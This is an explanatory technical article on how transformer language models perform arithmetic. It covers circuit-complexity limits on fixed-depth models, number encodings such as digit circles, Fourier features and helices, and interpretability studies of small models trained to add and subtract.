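In long multiplication of two 100-digit numbers, the middle column contains 100 products of single digits. AND and OR gates are bad at adding up so many values. A single 0 among its inputs makes an AND gate output 0, but parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, flips whenever any one input changes. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity unless their size grows faster than any polynomial.

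A circuit that could multiply could also compute parity. Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and put a zero in front of each, which gives 01 00 01 01, or 1,000,101. Multiply this by 01 01 01 01, or 1,010,101. The product is 1,010,203,020,201, which in pairs of digits is:

01 01 02 **03** 02 02 01

The middle pair is the sum of all four bits, which is three, so the parity is odd. Longer lists need more zeros between the bits to leave room for the count, but the numbers stay short enough for the argument to work. If multiplication were in AC⁰, parity would be too. Parity is not in AC⁰, so multiplication isn't either. Feng and colleagues use the same spacing for majority, the related problem of deciding whether at least half of the bits are ones.

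Threshold gates solve the problem. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a fixed number k of its inputs are 1. To count the ones among 100 inputs, a circuit can run 100 of these gates in parallel, with k from 1 to 100, and check where the outputs change from 1 to 0. The class TC⁰ consists of the problems that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates can solve, and it contains all of AC⁰.

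After counting, the circuit must still handle large carries. Feng and colleagues' algorithm for adding many numbers reduces the problem to adding two numbers. In 123 + 392 + 136, the column sums are 5, 14 and 11. Their last digits form 541, and their tens digits, each moved one place to the left, form 110. The answer is 541 + 110 = 651, and carry lookahead can do this last addition. With up to 100 numbers, the same method works on pairs of columns, because each pair adds up to at most 9,900 and its overflow fits into the next pair.

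A circuit can multiply in the same way. It computes all the digit products at once, adds them as a long list of numbers, and finishes with carry lookahead. This takes more steps than adding two numbers, but the count still does not grow with the number of digits.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰. They assume logarithmic precision, meaning that if the input has n tokens, every value inside the model has at most c log n bits, for some constant c. Calculating each value may also use only that much memory. Under these conditions, a threshold circuit can reproduce a transformer with d layers, and its depth is:

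3 + (9 + 2s)d

Here s is the depth of the circuit that approximately sums n values, as attention must do. For a model with 32 layers, the total is 291 + 64s. The formula does not include the length of the input.

The theorem sets an upper limit, but does not show that a transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰. It also concerns inputs that grow without bound, so a real model may still solve harder problems when they are short. The theorem does not rule out direct addition or multiplication, because both are in TC⁰.

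Feng and colleagues proved that suitable transformers exist and that the size they need depends on numerical precision. The entries below are all for a fixed number of layers, and width means the length of the model's internal vectors.

| Task | Fixed number of bits per value | Bits grow with log n |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | Width proportional to n² is enough | Fixed width is enough |
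| Adding k numbers of n digits | No polynomial width is enough | Fixed width is enough |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | No polynomial width is enough | Width proportional to n² is enough |

A value with a fixed number of bits can hold only small counts. A 4-bit value has 16 possible settings, but the tens column of 99 × 99 adds up to 162 before any carry. The model would have to spread the total over several values, and for long numbers this takes so many resources that fixed-depth models are limited to AC⁰.

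Every real model uses a fixed number of bits per number, but Feng and colleagues count 32-bit numbers as logarithmic precision because real inputs are also limited in length. Counting to 100,000, for example, takes only 17 bits.

Precision also matters for the noisy rounding that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B. A single weighted threshold gate can check whether the carry potential has reached 1, so this method is even shallower than carry lookahead. But the carry potential for the thousands is 0.999 in 4,728 + 5,271 and 1.000 in 4,728 + 5,272. Each further column whose digits sum to 9 adds another 9 after the decimal point in the first value. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, would round 0.999 to 1, so a single value in that format would be the same in both cases. Carry lookahead avoids this problem because it needs only yes-or-no values for each column.

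To test the effect of precision, Feng and colleagues trained transformers with three or five layers on about 51 million problems per task. Accuracy on sums of two numbers stayed above 94% up to 32 digits, both with 32-bit precision and with bfloat16. In decimal multiplication, the accuracy of the bfloat16 models dropped markedly at three digits with three layers and at four digits with five layers. When Feng and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, its accuracy at adding three longer numbers fell by nearly 20%.

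The results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they support it only weakly. The theorems describe how the required width grows as numbers get longer, and multiplications of up to five digits can hardly show that growth. In addition, the compression method used on Llama reduces the precision of only the stored weights, while the theorem limits the precision of both the weights and the vectors passing through the model.

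### Nested expressions and growing depth

In ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) × 2, each operation after the first needs the result of the one before it. Expressions like this seem to need more layers as they get longer. The standard test case is evaluating a logical formula, such as (x AND y) OR NOT z, given a value of 1 or 0 for each letter. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard, because arithmetic can express x AND y as x × y, and NOT x as 1 − x.

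Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) note in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that evaluating logical formulas is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with log n. "Complete" means that if fixed-depth threshold circuits could evaluate every formula, they could solve every problem in NC¹, so TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

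Most researchers expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but a proof seems far off. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) call it a big open problem whether even NEXP, a vastly larger class, contains anything outside TC⁰. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-produced results as of October 7, 2026, includes major theorems about other complexity classes, but none of its titles refers to a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

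If the classes differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision cannot evaluate nested expressions of every length in one forward pass. A little extra depth would help with some problems of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that repeat a block of layers, with the number of repeats growing with log n. Other researchers have trained models that also repeat a block of layers.

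Their main example is state tracking, in which each new symbol changes the state of a system and the model has to work out the final state. A carry is a simple case with only two states. Each column sets the carry to 1, sets it to 0 or leaves it unchanged, and so does any pair of neighbouring columns taken together. A model could therefore merge 64 columns into 32 pairs, then into 16 groups of four, and so on, and compute the final carry after six rounds. The same method works for systems with more states, even when no shortcut like carry lookahead is known.

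Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to solve any state-tracking problem with a fixed number of states on n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 262,144. If the model has to reuse the same block of layers, their design needs 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers.

They then trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, to keep track of a series of permutations of five objects. For each combination of depth and width, they took the best of several training runs and recorded how far into the sequence it stayed at least 95% accurate. The number of layers needed followed this formula closely (r² = 0.93):

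layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers, slightly more than the four in the theorem. According to the fitted curves, a six-layer model with a width of 512 could handle about 23 symbols. Doubling its width would raise this to about 30, and doubling its depth would raise it to about 55. With 24 layers, it could handle about 310. Models can therefore learn to make good use of extra depth, at least on this task. But permutations of five objects were chosen as a hard case, and adding or multiplying two numbers does not require depth that grows in this way.

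### Written steps as added depth

A model can also gain depth by writing out intermediate results. For ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) × 2, it can write 12, then 36, then 30, and finally 60, doing only one operation at a time.

A 32-layer model that writes 20 tokens before its answer can run through as many as 21 × 32 = 672 layers in sequence, because it feeds each written token back into layer 1. Later passes can also read the vectors from earlier positions, but layer 10, for example, reads only the output of layer 9. A result that first appears at layer 30 can therefore reach layer 1 only through a written token, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

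For this reason, Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem applies to each forward pass, not to a whole written solution. Their 2025 paper shows that transformers stay within TC⁰ even when they write out steps, if the number of steps grows only with log n. The number of possible token sequences of that length grows only polynomially, so a circuit could check them all in parallel. This result also concerns growing inputs, so it does not mean that ten written steps are useless for a particular multiplication.

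### Where the steps could take place

The calculation has to come after the digits have arrived and before the output begins, but this order doesn't confine it to the middle layers. Gathering the digits could take a single layer, and so could preparing the output, which would leave nearly all the layers available for the calculation.

Suppose the calculation takes six layers, as many as Yan's layers 14 to 19 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a 32-layer model, six consecutive layers could start at any of 27 places. The layers don't have to be consecutive, because the residual stream keeps each result available for later layers. The theory only requires that the steps come in the right order, so it allows any of the 906,192 ways to choose six layers out of 32.

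Merrill and Sabharwal's designs do their main work at different depths. In their repeated-block design for tracking a state over 64 symbols, the repeated block does the main work in layers 1 to 48, and nine more layers follow. Another design, which checks whether a path connects two points in a network, has 32 layers when the network has 128 points. The first 17 layers prepare the input, the next 14 do the search, and the last reads off the answer, so the main work is in the upper half.

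Small problems may need hardly any depth. A lookup table can compute any function of a few bits, and Merrill and Sabharwal build such a table as a circuit of depth 3 in their 2022 proof. A table of the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers would need a million entries, but it would still be shallow. If a model spreads three-digit addition over many layers, that is more likely due to the limited width of each layer or to how training went than to a need for that many steps.

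The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist. Training adjusts weights gradually to reduce errors, and may settle on an approximate method or find none that works. Ordinary training often fails to teach small transformers multiplication even when they have enough layers. The large models that Bie and colleagues tested could add, but they often got borderline carries wrong, which a model using exact carry lookahead would not do.

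## How numbers are encoded, and addition by rotation

The circuits described above take digits as 1s and 0s, but a transformer works with vectors. In Llama 3, 347 is a single token, and its vector is a list of 4,096 values learned in training. The network's design doesn't require this vector to contain a 3, a 4 and a 7, or to lie close to the vector for 348. How a model can add depends on how its vectors represent numbers. Researchers have found evidence that models encode a number as a magnitude along a line, as separate decimal digits, and as a set of waves.

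### Magnitude along a line

The simplest code would represent size with one direction in the residual stream, with larger numbers farther along it. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for such a direction in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained a linear regression at every layer to read the logarithm of each number. At every layer, the regression's output correlated strongly with the true value but came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. For 5,678, a margin of 1% covers everything from 5,622 to 5,734, so this code alone is far too coarse for exact sums.

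To find out whether Mistral-7B uses the line, the researchers pushed its vectors towards larger numbers while it added, and counted any increase in the answer as a success. The push worked best in layers 14 to 19 of 32, a relative depth of 0.44 to 0.59, where it succeeded 73% of the time. Yan placed the core of addition in the same layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Because an increase of any size counted, the test shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, but the model may not add along it.

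Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the model represents numbers as separate digits. Mistral splits 5678 into four tokens, and the vector at each token also carries the value of the number so far, such as 56 at the second digit. In 5678 + 1234, they replaced the vector at the 6 with the vector at the second digit of 9999, which carries the value 99. The model's output was 7,212, which is 5,978 + 1,234, so the swap had changed only the 6 to a 9.

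### Separate decimal digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began by examining wrong answers. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. If the model encoded each number as a noisy position on a line, near misses like 834 would be more common than errors like 823 or 633.

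They then trained probes that treat a digit as a position on a clock face with ten marks. The digit t corresponds to this point:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

A probe searches the vector for two directions that give these two coordinates. Levy and Geva trained one probe for each decimal place on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the other 200. They did the same for other number bases, with one mark on the clock face for each digit in the base. They counted a number as correct only if the probes got all its digits right.

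| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2000 (whole number on one circle) | 0% | 0% |

Base 2 is at a disadvantage because a number near 2,000 has eleven binary digits, and the probes must get every one right. The probes almost always failed in bases 9 and 11, which are a fairer comparison because numbers are about as long in them as in base 10. A decimal code is not very surprising in Mistral, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but Llama 3 also has one, even though its tokenizer keeps 347 as a single token.

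To test whether Llama 3 uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it problems like "375 + 0 =" and changed the vector for 375 at layer 3. Turning the point for the tens digit halfway round its circle should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% of cases for the tens and 15% for the units and hundreds. In about half of the cases, the answer was off by less than one unit of the changed digit (less than 10 for the tens). The same experiment with a linear code succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore influences the answer, but the model probably also stores the number in other ways, or has already passed some of the information on before layer 3.

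### Fourier features

Levy and Geva's clock face is one case of a more general code. Fourier features represent a number n by a point on each of several circles, and each circle has its own period T:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

With a period of 10, the point goes round once every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 347 share a position. With a period of 2, all even numbers share one position and all odd numbers share the opposite one.

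A model can add on these circles by adding angles. Here is 7 + 8:

| | Period 10 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle for 7 | 252° | 180° |
| Angle for 8 | 288° | 0° |
| Sum, without full turns | 180° | 180° |
| Result | last digit 5 | odd |

The answer could still be 5, 15 or 25. A circle with a period of 100 can distinguish these, because 25.2° + 28.8° = 54°, which is the position of 15. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 15 into 14 or 16. But this circle only has to give a rough size, since the period-10 circle gives the exact last digit. The 5 already implies that the answer is odd, but the period-2 circle makes the result more robust, because odd and even are 180° apart on it, while 5 and 6 are only 36° apart on the period-10 circle. That would fit the preserved parity that Bolton and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-2B's errors.

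To choose a token, the output step can give every possible answer c a score, adding up one term for each period:

score(c) = sum of cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

Each term is largest when c matches the sum on that circle. If the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all have equal weight, some of the scores for 7 + 8 are:

| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
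| 14 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The strongest wrong candidates are the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. A model that adds this way should therefore be off by 10 more often than by 1, and some models are. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10.

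### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou and colleagues did most of their work on GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model. They trained it further on word problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of them correctly. They then measured how much each attention and MLP output added to the score of each possible answer. Plotted against the answer, these contributions formed waves, and the most prominent short ones had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers.

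The researchers next removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of all layers.

| Removed from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

They concluded that the MLPs mainly supply the rough size of the answer, while attention mainly supplies the exact remainder, such as whether the answer is even or what its last digit is. The model's errors fit this division. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

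The split is much clearer for size than for remainders. Removing the short waves from attention alone left 78.4% of the answers correct, while removing them from the MLPs as well reduced accuracy to 27.1%. So the MLPs also carry information about the remainder. An attention output that contains the right remainder may also be passing on something an earlier MLP computed.

GPT-2-XL seems to have learned its waves from ordinary text. When the same network was trained from random weights on only the addition problems, it developed no short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained this way. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

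### A small network that adds by rotation

The idea of addition by rotation comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorized these pairs, and began to solve the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

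The residual stream does not hold the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, so the network cannot simply add two vectors. That would give cos(wa) + cos(wb), where w is 2π divided by the period, and not the cosine of the combined angle. It has to multiply values from the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 7 and 8 on the period-10 circle, the cosines are −0.309 and 0.309, and both sines are −0.951. The formulas give a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, which is the point at 180°, where 5 sits.

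Nanda and colleagues found that the network used five circles. For each circle, the cosine and sine of the combined angle explained more than 90% of the variation along specific directions in the MLP. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network clearly worse, while removing all the others made it slightly better because they contributed only noise. The researchers could also replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines without losing accuracy.

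Few studies of larger models have matched this level of detail. But the task is modular addition, where sums wrap around, unlike in ordinary addition. The result also depends on how the network is trained, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later work found other mechanisms for the same task under different training settings.

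### The helix in larger models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for addition by rotation in three general language models. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so that every number and answer was a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models store a number on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The distance along the helix represents the number's size, and the position around it represents the number's place on a circle. The proposed helix combines one line with four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line needs one term and each circle needs two, for a total of nine.

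To test it, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the vector at that number with a reconstruction of the vector for the right number and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The table gives the rise for the best layer in each case.

| Replacement | Rise in score | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
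| Four circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix preserved most of the information GPT-J needed for addition, and nearly all of that came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not preserve it, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix recovered only 66% of the effect and did worse than the nine directions with the most variation, so the model must also store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

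In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention copies the helices of the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 (relative depth 0.50 to 0.64) then combine them into a helix for the sum. The outputs of these MLPs fit that helix increasingly well and affect the answer mainly through later layers. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 (0.68 to 0.96) mostly read the finished helix and raise the answer's score.

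These results support the weak version of the claim about middle layers, at least for GPT-J and small sums. The strong version would also require that these MLPs do little else, which Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test.

They also differ from Zhou and colleagues on which parts of the model compute the sum. In GPT-J, the MLPs compute all of it, including its remainders. Some attention heads in layers 24 to 26 write the sum to the output, but they copy it from earlier MLPs at the same position. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, the short waves in its attention outputs could partly be copied from MLPs, which would reconcile the two studies.

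GPT-J's mistakes match the scores in the example above. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect that the errors come from the late layers that read the helix.

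They also calculated that adding along a line alone would give the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, even though the line they fitted to GPT-J's numbers was almost perfect (R² = 0.997). GPT-J itself got more than 80% of these sums right. The circles make small errors in the vectors much less harmful.

### One code in many models

Models from different companies encode numbers in very similar ways. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Probes based on sine waves recovered the numbers in ordinary sentences with more than 90% accuracy at most layers. In the Llama model with one billion weights, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the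 first and last.

The researchers attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, so it doesn't show that every layer calculates with the code.

They also tried to correct wrong answers by pushing the vectors towards the code for the right one. With the best layer and strength, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The researchers had to supply the right answer themselves, so the experiment shows that later layers can use such a code but doesn't explain why the model failed to produce it.

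Strong waves can appear even where there is no usable code, so a peak in the spectrum is weak evidence of one. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the counts of how often each number occurs in a training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a linear probe read the last digit from its vectors no better than chance. For the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

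### Digits, circles and longer numbers

The three codes may largely describe the same vectors. A short piece of a large circle looks almost straight, so a wave with a long period is hard to tell from a line. The period-10 circle is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit, and their circle for the tens digit is close to one with a period of 100. A half turn on the period-100 circle takes 75 to 25, the same change as replacing the 7 in 375 with a 2, so their intervention cannot distinguish between the two circles.

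Periods of 2, 5 and 10 also suit decimal numbers, because a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine its last digit. Fu and colleagues tested this by training models from random weights to add in other bases. In base 15, they could use probes to read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. They found no readable remainders in base 16, which is not the product of two smaller numbers that share no factor above 1.

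A good fit to a helix does not prove that the model rotates the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that certain MLPs receive the helices of two numbers and produce one for the sum, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines in between. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models, so that model may use other methods too. Another explanation is that the neurons apply many separate rules of thumb, which together could produce the same waves.

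Llama-3.1-8B seems to use its method of addition widely. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that the model adds months, weekdays and hours with the same base-10 mechanism, rather than a separate one for each cycle.

The largest gap concerns long numbers, since most of these experiments used numbers that fit in one token. In GPT-J, the encoding changes abruptly even between 99 and 100. Štefánik and colleagues could read the preceding group of digits from the last token of a long number with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens.

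On a single circle of period 100, adding 8 to 7 moves past 10 without a separate carry. Adding 75-digit numbers requires carries from one token's digits to the next, but none of the sums in the helix experiments did.

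## Small transformers trained to add and subtract

A chatbot learns arithmetic from a small part of an enormous body of text, so researchers rarely know which sums were in its training data. Some researchers therefore train very small transformers only on arithmetic examples they generate themselves. These networks are small enough that researchers can switch off each component in turn and see what goes wrong. Memorization is also easy to rule out, because there are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros). A model that trains on two million of them and then adds new pairs correctly must have learned some method of addition.

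### One layer and two columns of lookahead

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit is a separate token, and the model outputs the answer starting with the leftmost digit. The layer has three attention heads, units that run in parallel and can each take information from different tokens.

The researchers replaced the model's vectors with average values at each token position in turn, and found that nothing the model computed before the equals sign affected the answer. From the equals sign on, each forward pass works out one digit of the answer without using the results of earlier passes.

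For a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands, the work divides like this:

- One head adds the two digits in the thousands column and drops any ten.
- Another head checks whether the hundreds column adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The remaining head checks whether the tens column adds up to 10 or more.
- The MLP combines the three results into the answer digit.

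The results can occur in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorized the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this. On sums without carries, the loss (a measure of error) rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they replaced the output of the head that adds the digits, but only to 0.08 when they replaced the output of either of the other heads.

In terms of carry lookahead, the model computes only the first two terms for the carry into the thousands, g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁), and leaves out the third, p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀. This is enough for most sums. In 45 + 55 = 100, a carry has to pass through one column that adds up to 9, and the model gets it right. In 445 + 555 = 1,000, it has to pass through two:

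| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Carry found by the model's rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit by the model's rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the thousands digit, the rule uses only the hundreds and tens columns. Here both columns sum to nine and neither produces a carry on its own, so the rule misses the carry that comes from the units. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then found that the model had a high loss on such sums, even though they had added extra examples of them to the training data. They did not work out the procedure for the first two digits of the answer, which is somewhat different.

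### What a second layer adds

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that a one-layer model got 12,621 out of a million five-digit sums wrong, while a two-layer model got none wrong. Adding heads to the single layer did not solve the problem. Training the one-layer model on more examples with long chains made it learn faster but did not reduce its final loss.

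The method the researchers derived from the accurate models gives each column one of three states: 1 if its digits generate a carry, U (uncertain) if they add up to exactly 9, and 0 otherwise. To find the carry into a column, start with the column to its right and keep moving right while the state is U. The first state that isn't U is the carry. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are U and the units are 1, so the carry into the thousands is 1. The same rule works for a chain of any length, such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448 = 10,000,000,003.

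A second layer helps with this because its attention has access to what the first layer has computed at other positions, including the states of the columns. Attention in the first layer has access only to the digits. In the models that Quirke and colleagues examined most closely, first-layer heads produced three distinct groups of vectors, one for each state. Probes could recover the finished carry from the second layer, at the position where the model was about to write the digit that needed it. When the researchers swapped in a carry from another sum, only the affected digit changed. They could not show which head picks out the column that decides the carry.

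The researchers trained 46 models, 29 of which made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. Addition models for 5 to 13 digits made at most three. All 27 accurate models that could add contained the same subtasks in the same order, though the heads that performed each subtask varied between models. To check that they had found the parts that matter, the researchers kept 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model (counting each head or MLP separately at each token position) and replaced the rest with average values. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when the 48 components were chosen at random. In a harsher test, which kept the original 48 and replaced the rest with values from different sums, it retained 62%.

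Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division in two-layer models that write all three digits of a sum at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, with 9 as a special case. The second layer handles the carries. Without its MLP, the models mostly failed to carry. When only the first digit needed a carry, that digit was right 14% of the time and one too low the other 86%. In sums without carries, each digit was still right at least 90% of the time. Without the second layer's most important attention head, the models still carried where they should, but they also added a carry to about half of the first digits that needed none. So attention determines where a carry belongs, and the MLP adds it. All the sums were below 1,000, so no carry could pass through more than one column that added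 to 9.

| Step | Quirke and Barez (one layer) | Kruthoff (two layers) | Quirke and colleagues (two layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the digits in a column | Attention | Layer 1 | Layer 1 |
| Detect sums of 9 and of 10 or more | Attention | Layer 1 | Layer 1 |
| Find the incoming carry | MLP, from two columns | Layer 2 attention | Layer 2 |
| Add the carry | MLP | Layer 2 MLP | Last MLP |

Later work found the same order in other small models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a four-layer model trained to add two-digit numbers using as few attention links as possible. In its first layer, each answer digit attends to the matching digits of the two numbers. In the second, it attends to the carry, but only when there is one. A model trained without the goal of using few links also added correctly, but its attention was spread over many tokens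 and showed no such pattern. The division between layers may therefore be partly a product of the training method.

### Borrowing and the minus sign

Subtraction works in much the same way in Quirke and colleagues' models. A column needs to borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and does not if the upper digit is larger. If the two are equal, whether the column needs to borrow is uncertain and depends on the next column to the right.

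The same procedure determines the sign. In 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens digits are equal, but in the units 5 is smaller than 9. The borrow therefore passes through the tens and hundreds until there is no digit to borrow from, so the answer is negative. The model writes the minus sign first and then subtracts the first number's digits from the second's (3 − 3, 2 − 2 and 9 − 5), which gives −004.

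When it writes these digits, the model attends to the sign it has already written. If it had written a plus sign, the same method would continue with 996. The pretrained language models that Jobanputra and colleagues tested failed differently, often writing the right digits without the minus sign. They must therefore have had a way to find the size of the difference that did not depend on the written sign.

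Only two of the seven models trained on subtraction alone met the standard of fewer than ten errors per million. Models trained from scratch on both addition and subtraction did better, getting at most seven subtractions in a million wrong with numbers of up to eight digits.

Other mixed models started from a finished addition model. The researchers copied its weights into a larger network and trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one example, most of the 48 inherited components ended up working for more than one kind of problem:

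| Type of problem | Inherited components in use |
|---|---|
| Addition | 42 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 |

The first-layer heads that previously added two digits now compute their sum and both possible differences at once. Other first-layer heads read the plus or minus sign in the problem and the sign of the answer. All three types of problem share an MLP in the last layer, which then produces the right digit. The models became less accurate when the researchers repeatedly reset the inherited weights to their old values, so the addition parts had to change to handle subtraction.

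In the mixed model where Quirke and colleagues compared borrows with carries, both kinds of subtraction stored the borrow along nearly the same direction in the vectors, but addition stored the carry along a very different one. This model therefore does not represent a borrow as simply a negative carry, even though addition and subtraction share components.

The mixed models also showed that ablating components one at a time can miss some that matter. The researchers used this method to identify the important components, but when they kept only those in a six-digit model, accuracy fell to about half its former level on subtractions with positive answers and to 37% on those with negative answers. The method had missed about ten heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. Several of these heads do the same job, so removing any one of them has almost no effect. The same thing can happen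 in a large model, which has many more components that could replace each other.

### Writing the units first

Long chains are a problem only because the model writes the highest digit first. If it starts with the units, each digit it has written reveals whether there is a carry. Suppose a column contains the digits x and y, and the model has written z below them. Then:

the column passes on a carry exactly when z < x + y

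In 445 + 555, the units digits add up to 10, and the model writes 0. Since 0 is less than 10, there is a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, the carry makes 10, and the model writes 0 again. Since 0 is less than 9, there is another carry, and the hundreds work the same way. The model has to look back only one column on each pass, so one layer is enough for a chain of carries of any length.

In AdderBoard, a public contest that Papailiopoulos runs, entrants build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. They may reverse the digits. Among trained models with the same number of weights, those with one layer have done better than those with two. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) presents a one-layer model with 57 learned weights that writes the units digit first and got all 10,010 test sums right. Training examples with long chains of carries were essential.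 When Zarechnev used many more of them early in training and then reduced their share on a fixed schedule, all three runs of a slightly larger version succeeded, compared with about one in ten before.

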